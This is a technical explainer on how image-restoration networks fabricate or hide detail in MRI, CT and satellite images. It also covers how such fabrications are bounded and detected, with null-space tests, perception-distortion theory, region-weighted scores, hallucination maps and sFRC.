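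They compared these matches with the output of a diffusion model built for the task. The model's worst errors were often close to half the estimated diameter, which suggests that it was returning something near the centre of the feasible set and avoiding sharp detail. But the matching method treated each patch separately. In one scene, a patch of farmland in the middle of a forest was consistent with the satellite's data, though farmland would be unlikely there. A floor calculated this way is valid only if the matching patches could occur in those surroundings.

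The search failed completely on brain MRI. The researchers used more than 16,500 slices from the fastMRI data and simulated an eightfold acceleration. They didn't know the right noise level, so they took the two most similar recordings in the whole collection and checked whether noise could explain the difference between them. Noise could not explain it. A trained network restored details that distinguished the two slices, so the recordings must have contained information about those details.

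Finding no match doesn't prove the reconstruction is safe. Each slice has 102,400 pixels, and 16,500 slices are too few to expect two with different anatomy but nearly identical recordings. A finite collection can miss the two most distant objects in a feasible set, so the estimated diameter may be smaller than the true one but never larger. Iagaru and colleagues prove that the estimate rises to the true value as the collection grows, provided the sampling can reach every kind of realistic object.

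Half the estimated diameter is therefore a valid lower bound on the worst error, but the full estimate is not a safe upper bound, and some errors in the satellite test exceeded it. A large estimate is a good reason not to rely on any system for that detail, but a small estimate may only mean that the collection lacks the right examples.

### Pasting a detail into an output

When the search finds nothing, an evaluator can construct a second candidate by hand. Suppose a radiologist has a restored scan and wants to know whether it could be missing a cyst. Iagaru and colleagues suggest the following test:

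1. Check that the output is realistic and consistent with the recording. If it isn't, it is already inaccurate.
2. Copy a cyst from another scan and move it to the place in question. The proposed change is the difference between the cyst and what the output shows there.
3. Project the change onto the null space, which removes every part of it that the scanner would have measured.
4. Add what remains to the output and blend the edges.
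5. Decide whether the new image is still realistic.

In the MRI simulation, the projection converts the change to frequencies, deletes the frequencies the scan measured, and converts the rest back into an image. For the two-pixel sensor, the projection removes any change to the average. A change of (+3, −1) raises the average by 1, so the projection subtracts 1 from each pixel and leaves (+2, −2). Adding this to (6, 6) gives (8, 4), which also has an average of 6. A change of (+2, +2) becomes (0, 0) because the sensor would have measured all of it.

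If the new image is realistic and clearly shows a cyst, the recording is consistent with both a patient who has the cyst and one who doesn't. Any evidence from the clean output that the cyst is absent then comes only from the prior. If the projection distorts or removes the cyst, a real cyst like the one copied would have left a trace in the recording, so the radiologist can trust an output that matches the recording on whether such a cyst is present. The same test works for a structure the system may have invented, with plain tissue pasted over it.

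Iagaru and colleagues altered images of the brain slices in four ways. They added blood vessels, removed others, replaced a fluid-filled ventricle and added a pineal cyst, which is a sac of fluid on a small gland deep in the brain. All four altered images looked realistic. The researchers then calculated the recordings these images would produce and gave them to a U-Net, a common type of image-processing network, for reconstruction. None of the changes appeared in its output. A patient who really had the cyst would have received a scan that didn't show it.

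The disappearance is expected, because the projection gives the altered slice almost the same recording as the original, so any reasonably stable system will return almost the same image. More importantly, the cyst still looked like a cyst after the projection removed everything the scan could measure.

The result was different for a mass, because much of its signal lay in the measured frequencies and the projection changed its appearance considerably. A system consistent with that recording could not have invented the original mass. It was unclear whether the altered version could also pass for a real abnormality. If it could, the U-Net's failure to show it would matter.

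The researchers swapped the ventricles in 2,000 slices and kept 1,686 pairs after removing those with dissimilar recordings, inconsistent outputs or very different reconstructions. The larger of the U-Net's two possible errors must be at least half the distance between the two versions. It was usually of the same order as this minimum, but rarely as low. The network's output usually matched neither version. As with the satellite images, the full distance was not a reliable upper limit.

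The simulation probably exaggerates what a hospital scanner would miss at the same acceleration, because it merged the signals from the receiver coils into a single image before discarding measurements. A real accelerated scan records data from several coils, each with a different sensitivity across the head, and the extra information shrinks the null space. A real scan might therefore pick up a cyst that left no trace in the simulated data.

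In the satellite images, Iagaru and colleagues changed the condition of some buildings from good to poor, and the result remained realistic after projection. No system can determine the condition of those buildings from the 10-metre image alone. When the researchers tried to remove a group of houses, the projection only blurred them, because the houses had left a clear trace in the satellite's data. An analyst could reasonably trust a consistent output to show that houses are there but ignore what it suggests about their condition.

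Noise can hide a change that affects the recording only faintly. Projecting a detail onto the strict null space removes any part of it that has such a faint effect, which can make the detail look easier to rule out than it is. Projecting onto the generalised null space of Bhadra and colleagues keeps that part.

The pasting test also needs a known, linear forward model, which rules out many recordings that have passed through undocumented processing. The search can handle non-linear systems, and if the forward model is unknown, it can use stored pairs of objects and recordings instead.

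Both methods depend on the user's judgment. Someone has to decide whether an image is realistic, and pasting can only test details that someone thinks to paste. A successful paste shows that a cyst could be missing, but not how likely that is. Estimating how often such errors occur requires statistical calibration, which uses errors measured in similar cases.

If a medically important detail fits in the null space, changing the software won't recover it. The hospital needs more measurements, less noise or a second kind of scan. It can compare some of these options before scanning anyone, for instance by repeating the test with the forward model for a fourfold acceleration and checking whether the cyst is still there after the projection.

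## Choosing between a blurred output and a realistic one

When a recording doesn't determine a detail, the system's designer still has to decide what the output will show there. Suppose 1,000 patients produce the same recording, but at a certain spot 950 of them have healthy tissue and 50 have a bright lesion. If the software has learned these odds perfectly, its designer has four main options.

| Output | What the 1,000 patients' images show at the spot | What they hide |
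|---|---|---|
| Average of all plausible answers | A smudge with 5% of the lesion's brightness, in every image | That the true brightness is always 0% or 100% |
| One posterior sample | A full lesion in about 50 images, healthy tissue in the rest | That the software chose at random |
| Five posterior samples side by side | A full lesion in at least one sample for about 226 patients | The possibility of a lesion, for the other 774 |
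| A blank | Nothing | The odds, and anything the recording does settle there |

The average has the lowest squared error, but it shows a lesion as a faint smudge that a radiologist could easily overlook. A posterior sample, one random draw from the plausible answers, always looks like a real scan. But of the 50 lesions that such samples show, only two or three would be in patients who have one. The other 47 or so would be false, and about as many real lesions would be missing.

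Another option is to always show the likeliest answer, which here is healthy tissue. Every image then looks real, and the squared error is only about 5% higher than the average's, but all 50 lesions disappear. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, show a similar effect with noisy handwritten digits. One in eleven of their images was blank. As they added noise, the likeliest answer was more often a blank, because the blanks were all identical while each digit was written differently.

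Showing several samples makes it clear that other restorations were possible, but small random sets tend to repeat the most common one. Cohen, Bahat and colleagues (2023), in *From Posterior Sampling to Meaningful Diversity in Image Restoration*, used a diffusion model to fill in a masked part of a face. None of ten samples included glasses, but two of 100 did. At that rate, a random set of five would include glasses less than 10% of the time. They suggest drawing 100 samples and showing five that differ as much as possible. Online workers found these sets more varied than random ones.

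A set chosen this way shows which answers are possible but not how likely each one is, since an answer with a 2% chance can take up a fifth of the display. The designer should print each answer's frequency beside it. *FixAnything* (2026) proposes also treating disagreement among samples as a warning sign, but Iagaru and colleagues caution that a fabrication can appear with high confidence.

A blank is the only option nobody could mistake for anatomy, but it can discard real information, such as the two-pixel sensor's reading of 6. Merging the two pixels into one large pixel with a value of 6 would keep the measurement without inventing an edge. To decide where to do this, the designer needs something like the pasting test or an error bound calibrated on known cases.

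The choice depends on the use. The blurred average suits measurements such as total brightness, and a single realistic sample is fine for a family photograph if only its appearance matters. For diagnosis, the average needs to be shown with something that reveals the alternatives, such as a varied set of samples or a map of the uncertain regions.

### The perception-distortion trade-off

Blau and Michaeli prove that accuracy and realism conflict for any restoration method. They measure accuracy by distortion, the average dissimilarity between the outputs and the true objects, using any measure the evaluator chooses. Realism, which they call perceptual quality, depends on how closely the whole collection of outputs matches the collection of real images. It is perfect when even an ideal judge could only guess which collection a random image came from. A method that always shows healthy tissue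 fails this test because the real collection includes lesions.

The perception-distortion function gives the smallest mismatch that any method can achieve at a given level of distortion:

P(D) = the minimum of d(real images, outputs), over all methods with average distortion of at most D.

Here d measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero when they are identical. Blau and Michaeli prove that P(D) never rises as D increases. For most common choices of d the curve is also convex, so a very accurate method must give up a lot of realism to become slightly more accurate, and the reverse holds for a very realistic method.

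Perfect realism requires at most twice the minimum squared error, a loss of 3 decibels in peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). A sample from the posterior has exactly twice the expected squared error of the posterior mean. When Blau and Michaeli compared 16 super-resolution methods, none was both highly accurate and highly realistic. The most realistic had nearly twice the squared error of the most accurate.

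Realism often adds less error than that. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021) show in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* that other perfectly realistic methods can usually achieve lower squared error than posterior sampling. They also prove that, with squared error and their chosen measure of realism, blending the average with the best perfectly realistic output gives the optimal compromise at every level of realism between the two. A designer can approximate this by blending the outputs of an accurate network and a realistic one.

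Other methods adjust the balance within a single diffusion model. *Traversing Distortion-Perception Tradeoff using a Single Score-Based Generative Model* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) scales the random noise that the sampler adds at each step. The result ranges from close to the average with no noise to a posterior sample with full noise. *Stage-wise Distortion-Perception Traversal in Zero-shot Inverse Problems with Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) first estimates the most likely image as a stand-in for the average, then adds noise to it and samples from there, with more noise giving a more realistic result.

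An intermediate setting may weaken a fabrication without removing it. In the lesion example, an equal blend of the average and a sample with a false lesion would still show the lesion at about half its brightness.

### At least twice the inherent uncertainty

Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, prove a related result about uncertainty. The inherent uncertainty of a problem is how widely the possible objects vary once the recording is known. They measure it by entropy power, which is the variance of a simple bell-curve (Gaussian) distribution with the same entropy, or overall unpredictability:

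N(X|Y) = e^(2h/d) / (2πe),

where h is the entropy of the object X given the recording Y, and d is the number of values in the image. For a single Gaussian number, the entropy power is just the variance.

A method's uncertainty is the entropy power of its error, given the recording. The paper's standard of realism is stricter than Blau and Michaeli's because, for each recording, the method's outputs must have the same distribution as the objects that could have produced that recording.

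Perfect realism in this sense requires an uncertainty of at least 2N(X|Y), twice the inherent uncertainty. Given the recording, the output is then a random draw from the same distribution as the true object and independent of it. The error is the difference between the two, and its entropy power is at least the sum of theirs.

Suppose the signal is a single Gaussian number with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the recording adds independent Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. The average of the plausible signals is then half the recording, and the signal varies around that average with a variance of 0.5. For example, if the recording is 2, the average is 1.

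- The average answer has an error variance of 0.5, which is the inherent uncertainty.
- A realistic sample adds its own random variation of 0.5 to the average, so its error variance is 1.0.

For the points in between, the paper multiplies the inherent uncertainty by

η(P) = 2e^(2P/d) − √((2e^(2P/d) − 1)² − 1).

P is now the mismatch between the outputs and the possible objects, measured by the Rényi divergence of order ½. With d = 1 and P = 0.223, η is 1.25, so the error variance is 0.625. A method can reach this point by adding random variation of 0.125 to the average. Removing the remaining mismatch adds another 0.375 to the error variance.

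The doubling of the error depends on judging realism separately for each recording. Blau and Michaeli's standard doesn't require this, so a method could instead multiply the recording by 0.707. Its outputs would have a variance of 1, like the real signals, and its error would be only about 0.586 by Freirich and colleagues' formula. But this method gives one fixed answer per recording, so it doesn't show what other signals are plausible.

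If the recording fixes any one combination of pixels exactly, the entropy power of the whole image is zero, however uncertain the rest may be. For a noiseless two-pixel sensor, the bound of "at least twice the inherent uncertainty" would therefore be zero. An evaluator can avoid this by applying the formula only to what the recording leaves undetermined, such as the difference between the pixels.

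Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues also conclude that the trade-off becomes more severe in larger images. That holds if the total mismatch P stays fixed, but the formula depends only on P/d, the mismatch per pixel. If P/d stays the same, the trade-off is proportionally the same in a larger image.

Experiments on fourfold super-resolution of a standard set of photographs tested the idea with both conventional networks and diffusion models. Realism scores came from three automatic quality measures. The measure of uncertainty was an upper bound on entropy, calculated from the covariance of the errors, because the entropy of whole images couldn't be measured reliably. No method combined low uncertainty with high realism, and among the best methods small gains in realism came with large increases in uncertainty. Diffusion models that filled in missing parts of images showed the same pattern. Methods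 with higher uncertainty generally had larger pixel errors too.

These experiments are evidence that a trade-off exists, but they don't test the factor of two. The automatic raters score how good an image looks, not the mismatch in the theorem. The paper also treats uncertainty as a measure of hallucination without counting false objects or details.

### When the sharp image is right

Both trade-offs concern averages over many images, so they can't show that a particular sharp image is false. If the recording leaves little doubt, twice the inherent uncertainty is still very little, so a posterior sample will be almost exactly right. Even in the two-pixel example, where (9, 3) has an 80% chance and (3, 9) a 20% chance, a sample is exactly right 68% of the time, while the average, (7.8, 4.2), never is.

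Blurring has risks too. *Investigating the limited performance of a deep-learning-based SPECT denoising approach* (2022) examines a network that denoises SPECT images, a type of nuclear medicine scan. Denoising improved the standard scores for similarity to the reference but worsened detection of every type of defect tested. The authors suspect that the network smoothed away fine detail, which would especially affect small defects.

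Sereda and Jha (2026), in *One Step Is Optimal*, inserted artificial lesions into low-dose CT scans and measured how well a mathematical observer detected them before and after denoising. They tested three networks, each with three training methods and three random starts. Detectability of the brightest lesions fell in all 27 runs, by 7–8% on average, although networks trained on full-dose scans had cut pixel error by about 4 decibels. But the observer's score started at about 6, which is almost perfect detection, so a fall to 5.6 would hardly change how many lesions it missed. Detectability changed little for fainter lesions, where a loss would matter more.

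The SPECT result is therefore the better evidence that smoothing can hide disease. Neither study used human readers to measure detection, but both show that lowering pixel error doesn't always make a lesion easier to find.

### Changing how a diffusion model samples

Several recent methods try to reduce hallucination by changing the sampling process, but many of them target a different fault. In *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM*, Ashiq, Arora and colleagues (2026) compare DDPM, a standard sampler that adds fresh noise at each step, with DDIM, a standard sampler that doesn't. They prove that, for a simple mixture of Gaussians, DDIM can get stuck between two kinds of real example, whereas the added noise helps DDPM escape. For two-pixel images, DDIM might return (6, 6) when the only real examples are (9, 3) and (3, 9).

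*Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (Chandran, Anumasa and Liu, 2025) and *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026) also present methods meant to keep samples out of such gaps. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) reports up to 70% fewer hallucinations on toy and controlled data. These methods make impossible outputs rarer, but in restoration, replacing (6, 6) with (9, 3) doesn't help if the object is (3, 9), and it makes the error harder to notice.

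Jin and colleagues' June 2026 restoration method, Robust Prior Update, changes how a common sampler called DPS moves towards likely images. Before each move, it takes a small step backwards and computes the move the model would make from there. It then applies that move at the original position, followed by the usual kind of correction towards the recording. This is meant to make the sampler rely less on moves that would change if the image were slightly different.

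The researchers restored 1,000 images for each of six tasks. The table gives accuracy as PSNR (higher is better) and realism as FID, which measures mismatch with real images (lower is better). The last column gives results from two or three readers who compared both restorations with the original image.

| Task | PSNR, DPS → new | FID, DPS → new | New closer / DPS closer / tie |
|---|---|---|---|
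| Faces, missing square | 19.72 → 20.40 | 45.44 → 50.35 | 102 / 10 / 888 |
| Faces, Gaussian blur | 17.71 → 17.84 | 33.54 → 36.61 | 25 / 4 / 971 |
| Faces, motion blur | 18.56 → 18.69 | 35.90 → 39.05 | 23 / 5 / 972 |
| Varied photographs, missing square | 21.00 → 21.06 | 94.52 → 98.18 | 20 / 16 / 964 |
| Varied photographs, Gaussian blur | 20.41 → 20.51 | 83.99 → 87.30 | 8 / 3 / 989 |
| Varied photographs, motion blur | 19.80 → 19.95 | 81.35 → 85.74 | 5 / 6 / 989 |

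In the paper's headline result for faces with a missing square, readers preferred the new method in 91.1% of cases that weren't ties. That is 102 of 112 images, and about 10% of the full 1,000. This preference is unlikely to be due to chance, but readers showed no clear preference on the varied photographs.

The readers judged which restoration looked more like the original and didn't count false details. A tie could mean that both restorations were faithful or that neither was. In 84% of individual ratings in the missing-square test on faces, readers judged that both looked like the original, even though the software had filled in about a quarter of each image, which suggests that their standard was generous. Without the original to compare against, readers had no clear preference on the blurred faces, so a user would rarely notice the improvement.

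The limits and the half-diameter bound still apply, because they cover any method that works only from the recording. A new sampler can improve both accuracy and realism if the old one fell short of the best possible trade-off. Here accuracy rose and realism fell in all six tasks, which looks more like a move along the trade-off. A better test would be to reduce the sampling noise in ordinary DPS until its FID matched the new method's, then count the false details in both methods' outputs.

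## Testing outputs against the recording and a trusted reference

Counting false details requires comparing the output with either the recording or a reference, which is a trusted, fuller recording of the same object. Comparing with the recording is easier, but it reveals only intrinsic fabrications. Finding extrinsic ones requires a reference.

### Checking the output against the recording

To test data consistency, the evaluator passes the output through the forward model and subtracts the result from the recording. The remainder should look like noise of about the expected strength. If it is clearly stronger, or contains recognisable shapes, the output contradicts the data.

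The fabrications that Kim and colleagues planted in brain images show what this test catches. They altered the contrast of 1,450 high-quality brain slices, shrank each slice fourfold and blurred it. They restored every slice with the diffusion sampler DPS, then made two more versions of each, one with intrinsic fabrications and one with extrinsic ones, giving 4,350 images in total.

The researchers' software, HalluGen, plants an intrinsic fabrication by reversing the sampler's usual correction towards the recording inside one to three patches, each 16 to 24 pixels wide. It plants an extrinsic fabrication by keeping the correction but adding a push away from the true image. The push acts on both the pixels and the visual features that a separate, pretrained network extracts, because pushing on pixels alone produced only weak changes. HalluGen stops pushing for the last few steps so the diffusion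 model can blend each patch into its surroundings. A final check rejects images that don't fit the intended type of fabrication.

The test easily detects the intrinsic fabrications, whose error against the recording was 0.039, compared with 0.006 for ordinary restorations. The extrinsic fabrications had an error of only 0.003, so any tolerance strict enough to reject them would also reject ordinary restorations.

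The evaluator should check the mismatch area by area. A 20 × 20 pixel patch covers 0.6% of a 256 × 256 slice. If the error is 0.039 inside the patch and 0.006 everywhere else, the average for the whole recording is 0.0062, which is too close to 0.006 for anyone to notice.

An MRI recording consists of frequencies, so a mismatch in it has no obvious location in the image. Bhadra and colleagues locate mismatches with a measurement-space hallucination map. They convert the recording into an image, with everything unmeasured set to zero, and subtract it from the measured part of the output. The difference shows where the output departs from the data. The map needs no reference, but it doesn't isolate the prior's effect, because the two images may carry the scanner's noise differently.

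The consistency test is only as reliable as the forward model and the data. In Bhadra and colleagues' simulated scans, measurement errors caused false structure that would pass the test because it agrees with the faulty recording.

### Why one score for the whole image misleads

With a reference, the obvious next step is to calculate a standard similarity score. PSNR is the most common:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(M² / mean squared error),

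where M is the largest possible pixel value. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows and averages the results. LPIPS compares the features that a network trained on ordinary photographs extracts from the two images. According to a review of these scores in *M3-Score* (2026), LPIPS agrees better than the other two with human judgments of photographs, but it keeps the biases of its training images.

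All three average over the image, which hides small errors. Suppose a 256 × 256 image has pixel values from 0 to 1. One restoration blurs the image slightly, changing a fifth of the pixels by 0.05 each, for a mean squared error of 0.0005 and a PSNR of 33.0. Another is perfect except for a false vessel, which changes 100 pixels by 0.4 each. Its mean squared error is 0.00024 and its PSNR is 36.1, so the image with the false vessel scores 3 decibels higher.

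Kim and colleagues found real cases, in photographs of industrial parts and in brain tumour scans, where PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS all rated sharp images with false content above slightly blurred correct ones. But *Similarity and Quality Metrics for MR Image-To-Image Translation* (2024) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that PSNR and SSIM penalise blur too little and rate blurred images above images with other distortions.

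Considering the scores separately resolves part of the disagreement. Kim and colleagues blurred their ordinary restorations by increasing amounts and compared them with the planted fabrications. Averaged across blur levels, the blurred image had the better PSNR in about 76% of comparisons with intrinsic fabrications and 49% with extrinsic ones. It had the better LPIPS in only 14% and 12%, respectively. PSNR is therefore fairly tolerant of blur, unlike LPIPS.

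The two papers still conflict over SSIM, for which Kim and colleagues reported figures of 22% and 8%. This is probably because the planted patches cover less than 3% of an image, whereas distortions such as a sideways shift affect all of it. More importantly, both papers found that neither PSNR nor SSIM adequately penalises errors in which a network replaces one structure with another.

The next table gives Kim and colleagues' results for detecting fabrications. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen image with a fabrication scores worse than a randomly chosen one without, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. For the last column, the researchers hand-labelled 300 outputs from three ordinary restoration networks.

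| Score | Planted intrinsic | Planted extrinsic | Real outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| SSIM | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Multi-scale SSIM | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| LPIPS | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| SHAFE with ResNet50 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| SHAFE with DINOv3 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

Multi-scale SSIM, which repeats the SSIM comparison at several sizes, did well on intrinsic fabrications but very badly on extrinsic ones. Its figure of 0.21 on extrinsic fabrications means that the image with the fabrication got the better score 79% of the time.

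### Giving more weight to the worst area

A simple remedy is to calculate the error separately for each region and give the worst region the most weight. Iagaru and colleagues define a family of scores that does this. In the example above, the false vessel has a mean squared error of 0.0625 within a 16 × 16 region, while the blur's error can't exceed 0.0025 in any region, so the false vessel now scores worse than the blur.

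SHAFE, the score that Kim and colleagues developed, applies the same idea to visual features. It removes the finest detail from both images, extracts features with a pretrained network and measures the difference in each patch. It then averages the patches with weights that rise exponentially with the difference:

weight of patch i = exp(dᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(dⱼ/τ),

where dᵢ is the patch's difference and τ controls how strongly the worst patches dominate. Suppose 99 patches have a difference of 0.02 and one has a difference of 0.12. Their plain average is 0.021, but with τ = 0.01 the SHAFE score is almost 0.12.

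SHAFE did much better than the standard scores on planted fabrications. On real outputs, its result depended on the network that supplied the features. It was 0.79 with DINOv3 but 0.58 with ResNet50, the same as for PSNR. Even the DINOv3 version, at its best cut-off, missed 30% of images with fabrications and wrongly flagged 26% of those without. SHAFE is also weak on fine grid patterns and can react strongly to harmless brightness differences at the edge of the brain.

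For enlarged photographs, *VHA* (2026) proposes asking a vision-language model questions about both the output and the reference. Comparing the answers in both directions is meant to reveal details the output lost and details it added. The scores correlated well with human judgments of hallucination.

A developer could try several scores and publish the most flattering, which *Agreement of Image Quality Metrics with Radiological Evaluation* (2024) calls "metric-picking". An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the scores, regions and cut-offs before seeing any results. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the choice should depend on the image's purpose. An image with a low error can still fail to show the lesion the examination was meant to find.

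### Mapping errors in the null space

Scores measure how much an output differs from its reference, but not whether the prior caused the difference. To separate the causes, Bhadra and colleagues compute a second map, the null-space hallucination map. They remove the measured part from both the output and the true object, then subtract one remainder from the other.

Take the two-pixel sensor again, with a true object of (3, 9), a reading of 6 and an output of (10, 6).

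- The output's average is 8, so its measured part is (8, 8) and its null-space part is (2, −2).
- The plainest image that fits the reading is (6, 6). Subtracting it from (8, 8) gives a measurement-space map of (2, 2).
- The true object's null-space part is (−3, 3). Subtracting it from (2, −2) gives a null-space map of (5, −5).

The two maps add up to the total error, (7, −3). Computing the first map required only the reading, but computing the second required the true object, because the reading contains no information about the difference between the pixels. If the output had been (9, 3), the first map would have been (0, 0) and the second would have contained all of the error.

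Bhadra and colleagues also set the null-space map to zero wherever the output's null-space part is zero. A method that leaves the unmeasured part blank therefore gets an empty map, even though its image may lack much real detail.

A full map contains many small differences that no doctor would care about, so the researchers smoothed each map, kept the brightest 5% and discarded areas smaller than 100 pixels. This helps a reader find the worst areas, but it highlights something in almost any image, even a very good one, so the highlighted area is a poor measure of how much of an output is fabricated.

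A U-Net trained on adult brain scans was tested on 69 simulated adult scans and 69 from children in an epilepsy study. In the highlighted areas, its median SSIM was 0.84 for adults and 0.75 for children, compared with 0.71 and 0.73 for total variation. The network's advantage therefore fell from 0.13 on scans like those it was trained on to 0.02 on the children's scans.

The maps require a linear forward model and, for large images, heavy computation, although faster approximate methods exist. They also don't suit every task. *Hallucination Index* (Tivnan, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) points out that a scanner that records every pixel but adds noise has no null space. The null-space map would be empty, yet a generative denoiser could still turn the noise into false structure.

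Their alternative, the Hallucination Index, compares two collections of images. One contains many restorations of the same object, each from a recording with different noise. The other contains copies of the true image with ordinary noise added at the level the restorations appear to have. The index is the Hellinger distance between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

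Tivnan and colleagues tried this on electron microscope images of brain cells, using 64 noisy recordings of each of 1,000 test images. As the diffusion model removed more noise, the squared error fell but the index rose. They conclude that more aggressive denoising causes more hallucination.

Some of that rise follows from the definition. If a restored pixel is wrong by 1 unit on average and the noise in both collections has a standard deviation of 1, the index is 0.34. If the noise in both falls to 0.25 with the same average error, the index rises to 0.93. Tivnan and colleagues acknowledge that the index is always 1 for outputs that are supposed to have no noise. It therefore cannot rank most restoration systems, which aim to produce noiseless images.

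Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2025) add in *DREAM* that nobody has established what value of the index would be clinically unacceptable. The index also doesn't reflect location, although a false hot spot in the liver could matter far more than one in the bowel. They suggest calculating it for small patches and giving more weight to important organs.

### Comparing patches by spatial frequency

Scanning Fourier ring correlation (sFRC), a method from researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), checks for local errors without the forward model, which developers often lack. It is based on Fourier ring correlation, which microscopists use to measure resolution. Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, turned to it after calculating SSIM and squared error on small patches and finding no pattern that reliably separated fabricated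 patches from faithful ones.

Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that carry its overall shading to fine ones that carry its sharpest edges. The spatial frequency of a pattern is the number of waves per millimetre. sFRC uses these patterns as follows:

1. Cut a patch from the output and the matching patch from the reference.
2. Split both patches into their wave patterns, and group patterns of similar frequency into rings.
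3. For each ring, calculate the correlation between the two patches.
4. Find the frequency at which the correlation falls below a fixed level, such as 0.5.
5. Flag the patch if this happens at a lower frequency than a preset limit, called the hallucination threshold.
6. Repeat for every patch in the image.

The correlation in step 3 is

FRC = Σ F₁F₂* / √(Σ|F₁|² × Σ|F₂|²),

where F₁ and F₂ are the strengths of the patterns in the two patches, the star marks the complex conjugate and each sum covers one ring. A value of 1 means that the patterns match apart from overall strength.

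Broad patterns usually match the reference even in a patch with a fabrication. The finest patterns are mostly noise and rarely match, even between two full scans of the same object. Fabrications are therefore easiest to detect in patterns of intermediate size.

#### Setting the threshold from examples

In the first experiment, a network enlarged CT images that the researchers had shrunk fourfold. The shrunken images kept only the lowest quarter of the frequency range, up to about 0.26 waves per millimetre, so any finer detail had to come largely from the prior.

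After consulting an FDA medical officer, the researchers marked three kinds of fabrication on five output images: plaque-like spots, indentations and distorted small structures. For each marked patch, they found the frequency at which the correlation fell below 0.5. The rule is to set the threshold just above the highest of these frequencies, so that sFRC flags every marked example. This gave 0.35 waves per millimetre. They lowered it to 0.33, which still caught all three kinds and should cause fewer false alarms.

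For CT, the researchers chose patches of 64 × 64 pixels. In patches of 96 × 96 or more, correct detail outweighed the fabrications, while patches of 32 × 32 or less caused too many false alarms.

#### Results on CT

The test used 188 images, or 12,032 patches. The network, SRGAN, had been trained on scans processed with a smooth kernel, a setting that suppresses noise and softens edges. The researchers tested it on smooth scans and on versions of the same scans processed with a sharp kernel, which was not used in its training. They also tested a second network, SR-WGAN, and plain bicubic interpolation, which fills in each new pixel from its neighbours.

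| Method | Patches flagged, smooth scans | Patches flagged, sharp scans | PSNR, smooth / sharp |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRGAN | 3.7% | 6.5% | 36.7 / 33.7 |
| SR-WGAN | 4.2% | 7.5% | 39.9 / 36.1 |
| Bicubic interpolation | 36.8% | 39.0% | 33.9 / 32.9 |

Some of the flagged errors could have misled a doctor. In one image, a single loop of bowel appeared as two. In another, the network had made some fat as dark as air, and radiologists look for even small amounts of air where there should be none.

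SR-WGAN had a clearly better PSNR than SRGAN but more flagged patches. This suggests that a better PSNR doesn't guarantee less fabricated detail, although Kc and colleagues accept that some of the extra flags could be false alarms.

These percentages are not fabrication rates, because sFRC flags a patch for missing detail as readily as for false detail. Bicubic interpolation, for example, adds no crisp structures, but its patches are flagged because it loses most fine detail. An evaluator who preferred the lowest rate would choose a sharp image with occasional fabrications over one that is only blurred. A person therefore needs to look at each flagged patch and decide whether it is visibly blurred or contains false detail that looks real.

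SRGAN's rate rose by 2.8 percentage points on sharp scans, but the rate for interpolation, which has no training data, also rose by 2.2 points. Much of the increase may therefore have come from sharp scans being harder to restore by any method. SRGAN's rate did rise far more in proportion, and the researchers show an indentation that SRGAN added to a sharp scan but that was largely absent when it restored the smooth version.

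All 188 images, including the five used to set the threshold, came from one patient. The experiment shows that sFRC can find fabrications, but it can't show how common they are among patients.

sFRC also missed several fabrications in individual images. If a false structure is spread over several patches, or sits in a mostly uniform area, each patch may correlate just well enough to pass. In one series of abdominal images, sFRC missed some false structures in one slice but flagged the same regions in slices a little further on. An evaluator should therefore run it on the whole stack and check the slices on either side of each flag.

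#### Results on MRI and sparse-view CT

For MRI, Kc and colleagues set the threshold without expert marks. They used the same U-Net as Bhadra and colleagues and five of the same children's scans. They adjusted sFRC on one scan until its flags matched the hallucination maps as closely as possible, then tested it on the other four.

| Share of MRI data used | Method | Patches flagged, out of 196 |
|---|---|---|
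| All | Direct reconstruction | 2 |
| Half | Direct reconstruction | 22 |
| A third | Direct reconstruction | 60 |
| A third | U-Net | 43 |
| A third | Total variation | 42 |

The U-Net and total variation had almost the same number of flagged patches, and both had far more than direct reconstruction from half the data. Neither prior made up for the missing measurements. With only four scans, a difference of one patch is too small to be meaningful.

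The flags overlapped heavily with the hallucination maps, but each method found errors that the other missed. Both missed a spot where the U-Net had altered grooves in the brain's surface and thickened the grey matter. A medical officer who reviewed the flagged patches found something wrong with nearly all of them. The paper doesn't report what share of all fabrications sFRC caught, which is what an evaluator would most want to know.

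Kc and colleagues also calculated the Hellinger distance for these scans. It was 0.264 for direct reconstruction from all the data and 0.230 for the U-Net with a third of the data, so the more faithful images had the worse score.

The last experiment used PAIL, a recent method that combines a trained network with the physics of CT, to reconstruct a slice from only 36 X-ray angles. With the threshold at 0.33, sFRC flagged nothing. When the researchers raised it to 0.50 and used smaller patches, sFRC flagged several areas. Comparison with the full scan confirmed errors there, including false dark bands, altered bowel and lost boundaries between muscles.

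A clean result therefore means only that the output is faithful down to a certain level of detail. Kc and colleagues propose plotting the share of flagged patches against the threshold, which would show where a system's accuracy starts to break down. They haven't yet checked such curves against doctors' findings.

### Who decides what is false

*Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025) argues that imaging is unusual in that the truth is accessible, so evaluators can identify errors with certainty. A good reference shows how bright each pixel should be, apart from noise, but someone still has to decide which differences amount to false anatomy.

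Two experts who marked hallucinated patches in 50 images for Kim and colleagues agreed poorly. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.30, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers give 0.60 as the usual minimum. If each expert had marked a fifth of the patches, for example, a kappa of 0.30 would mean that each marked fewer than half of the patches the other marked.

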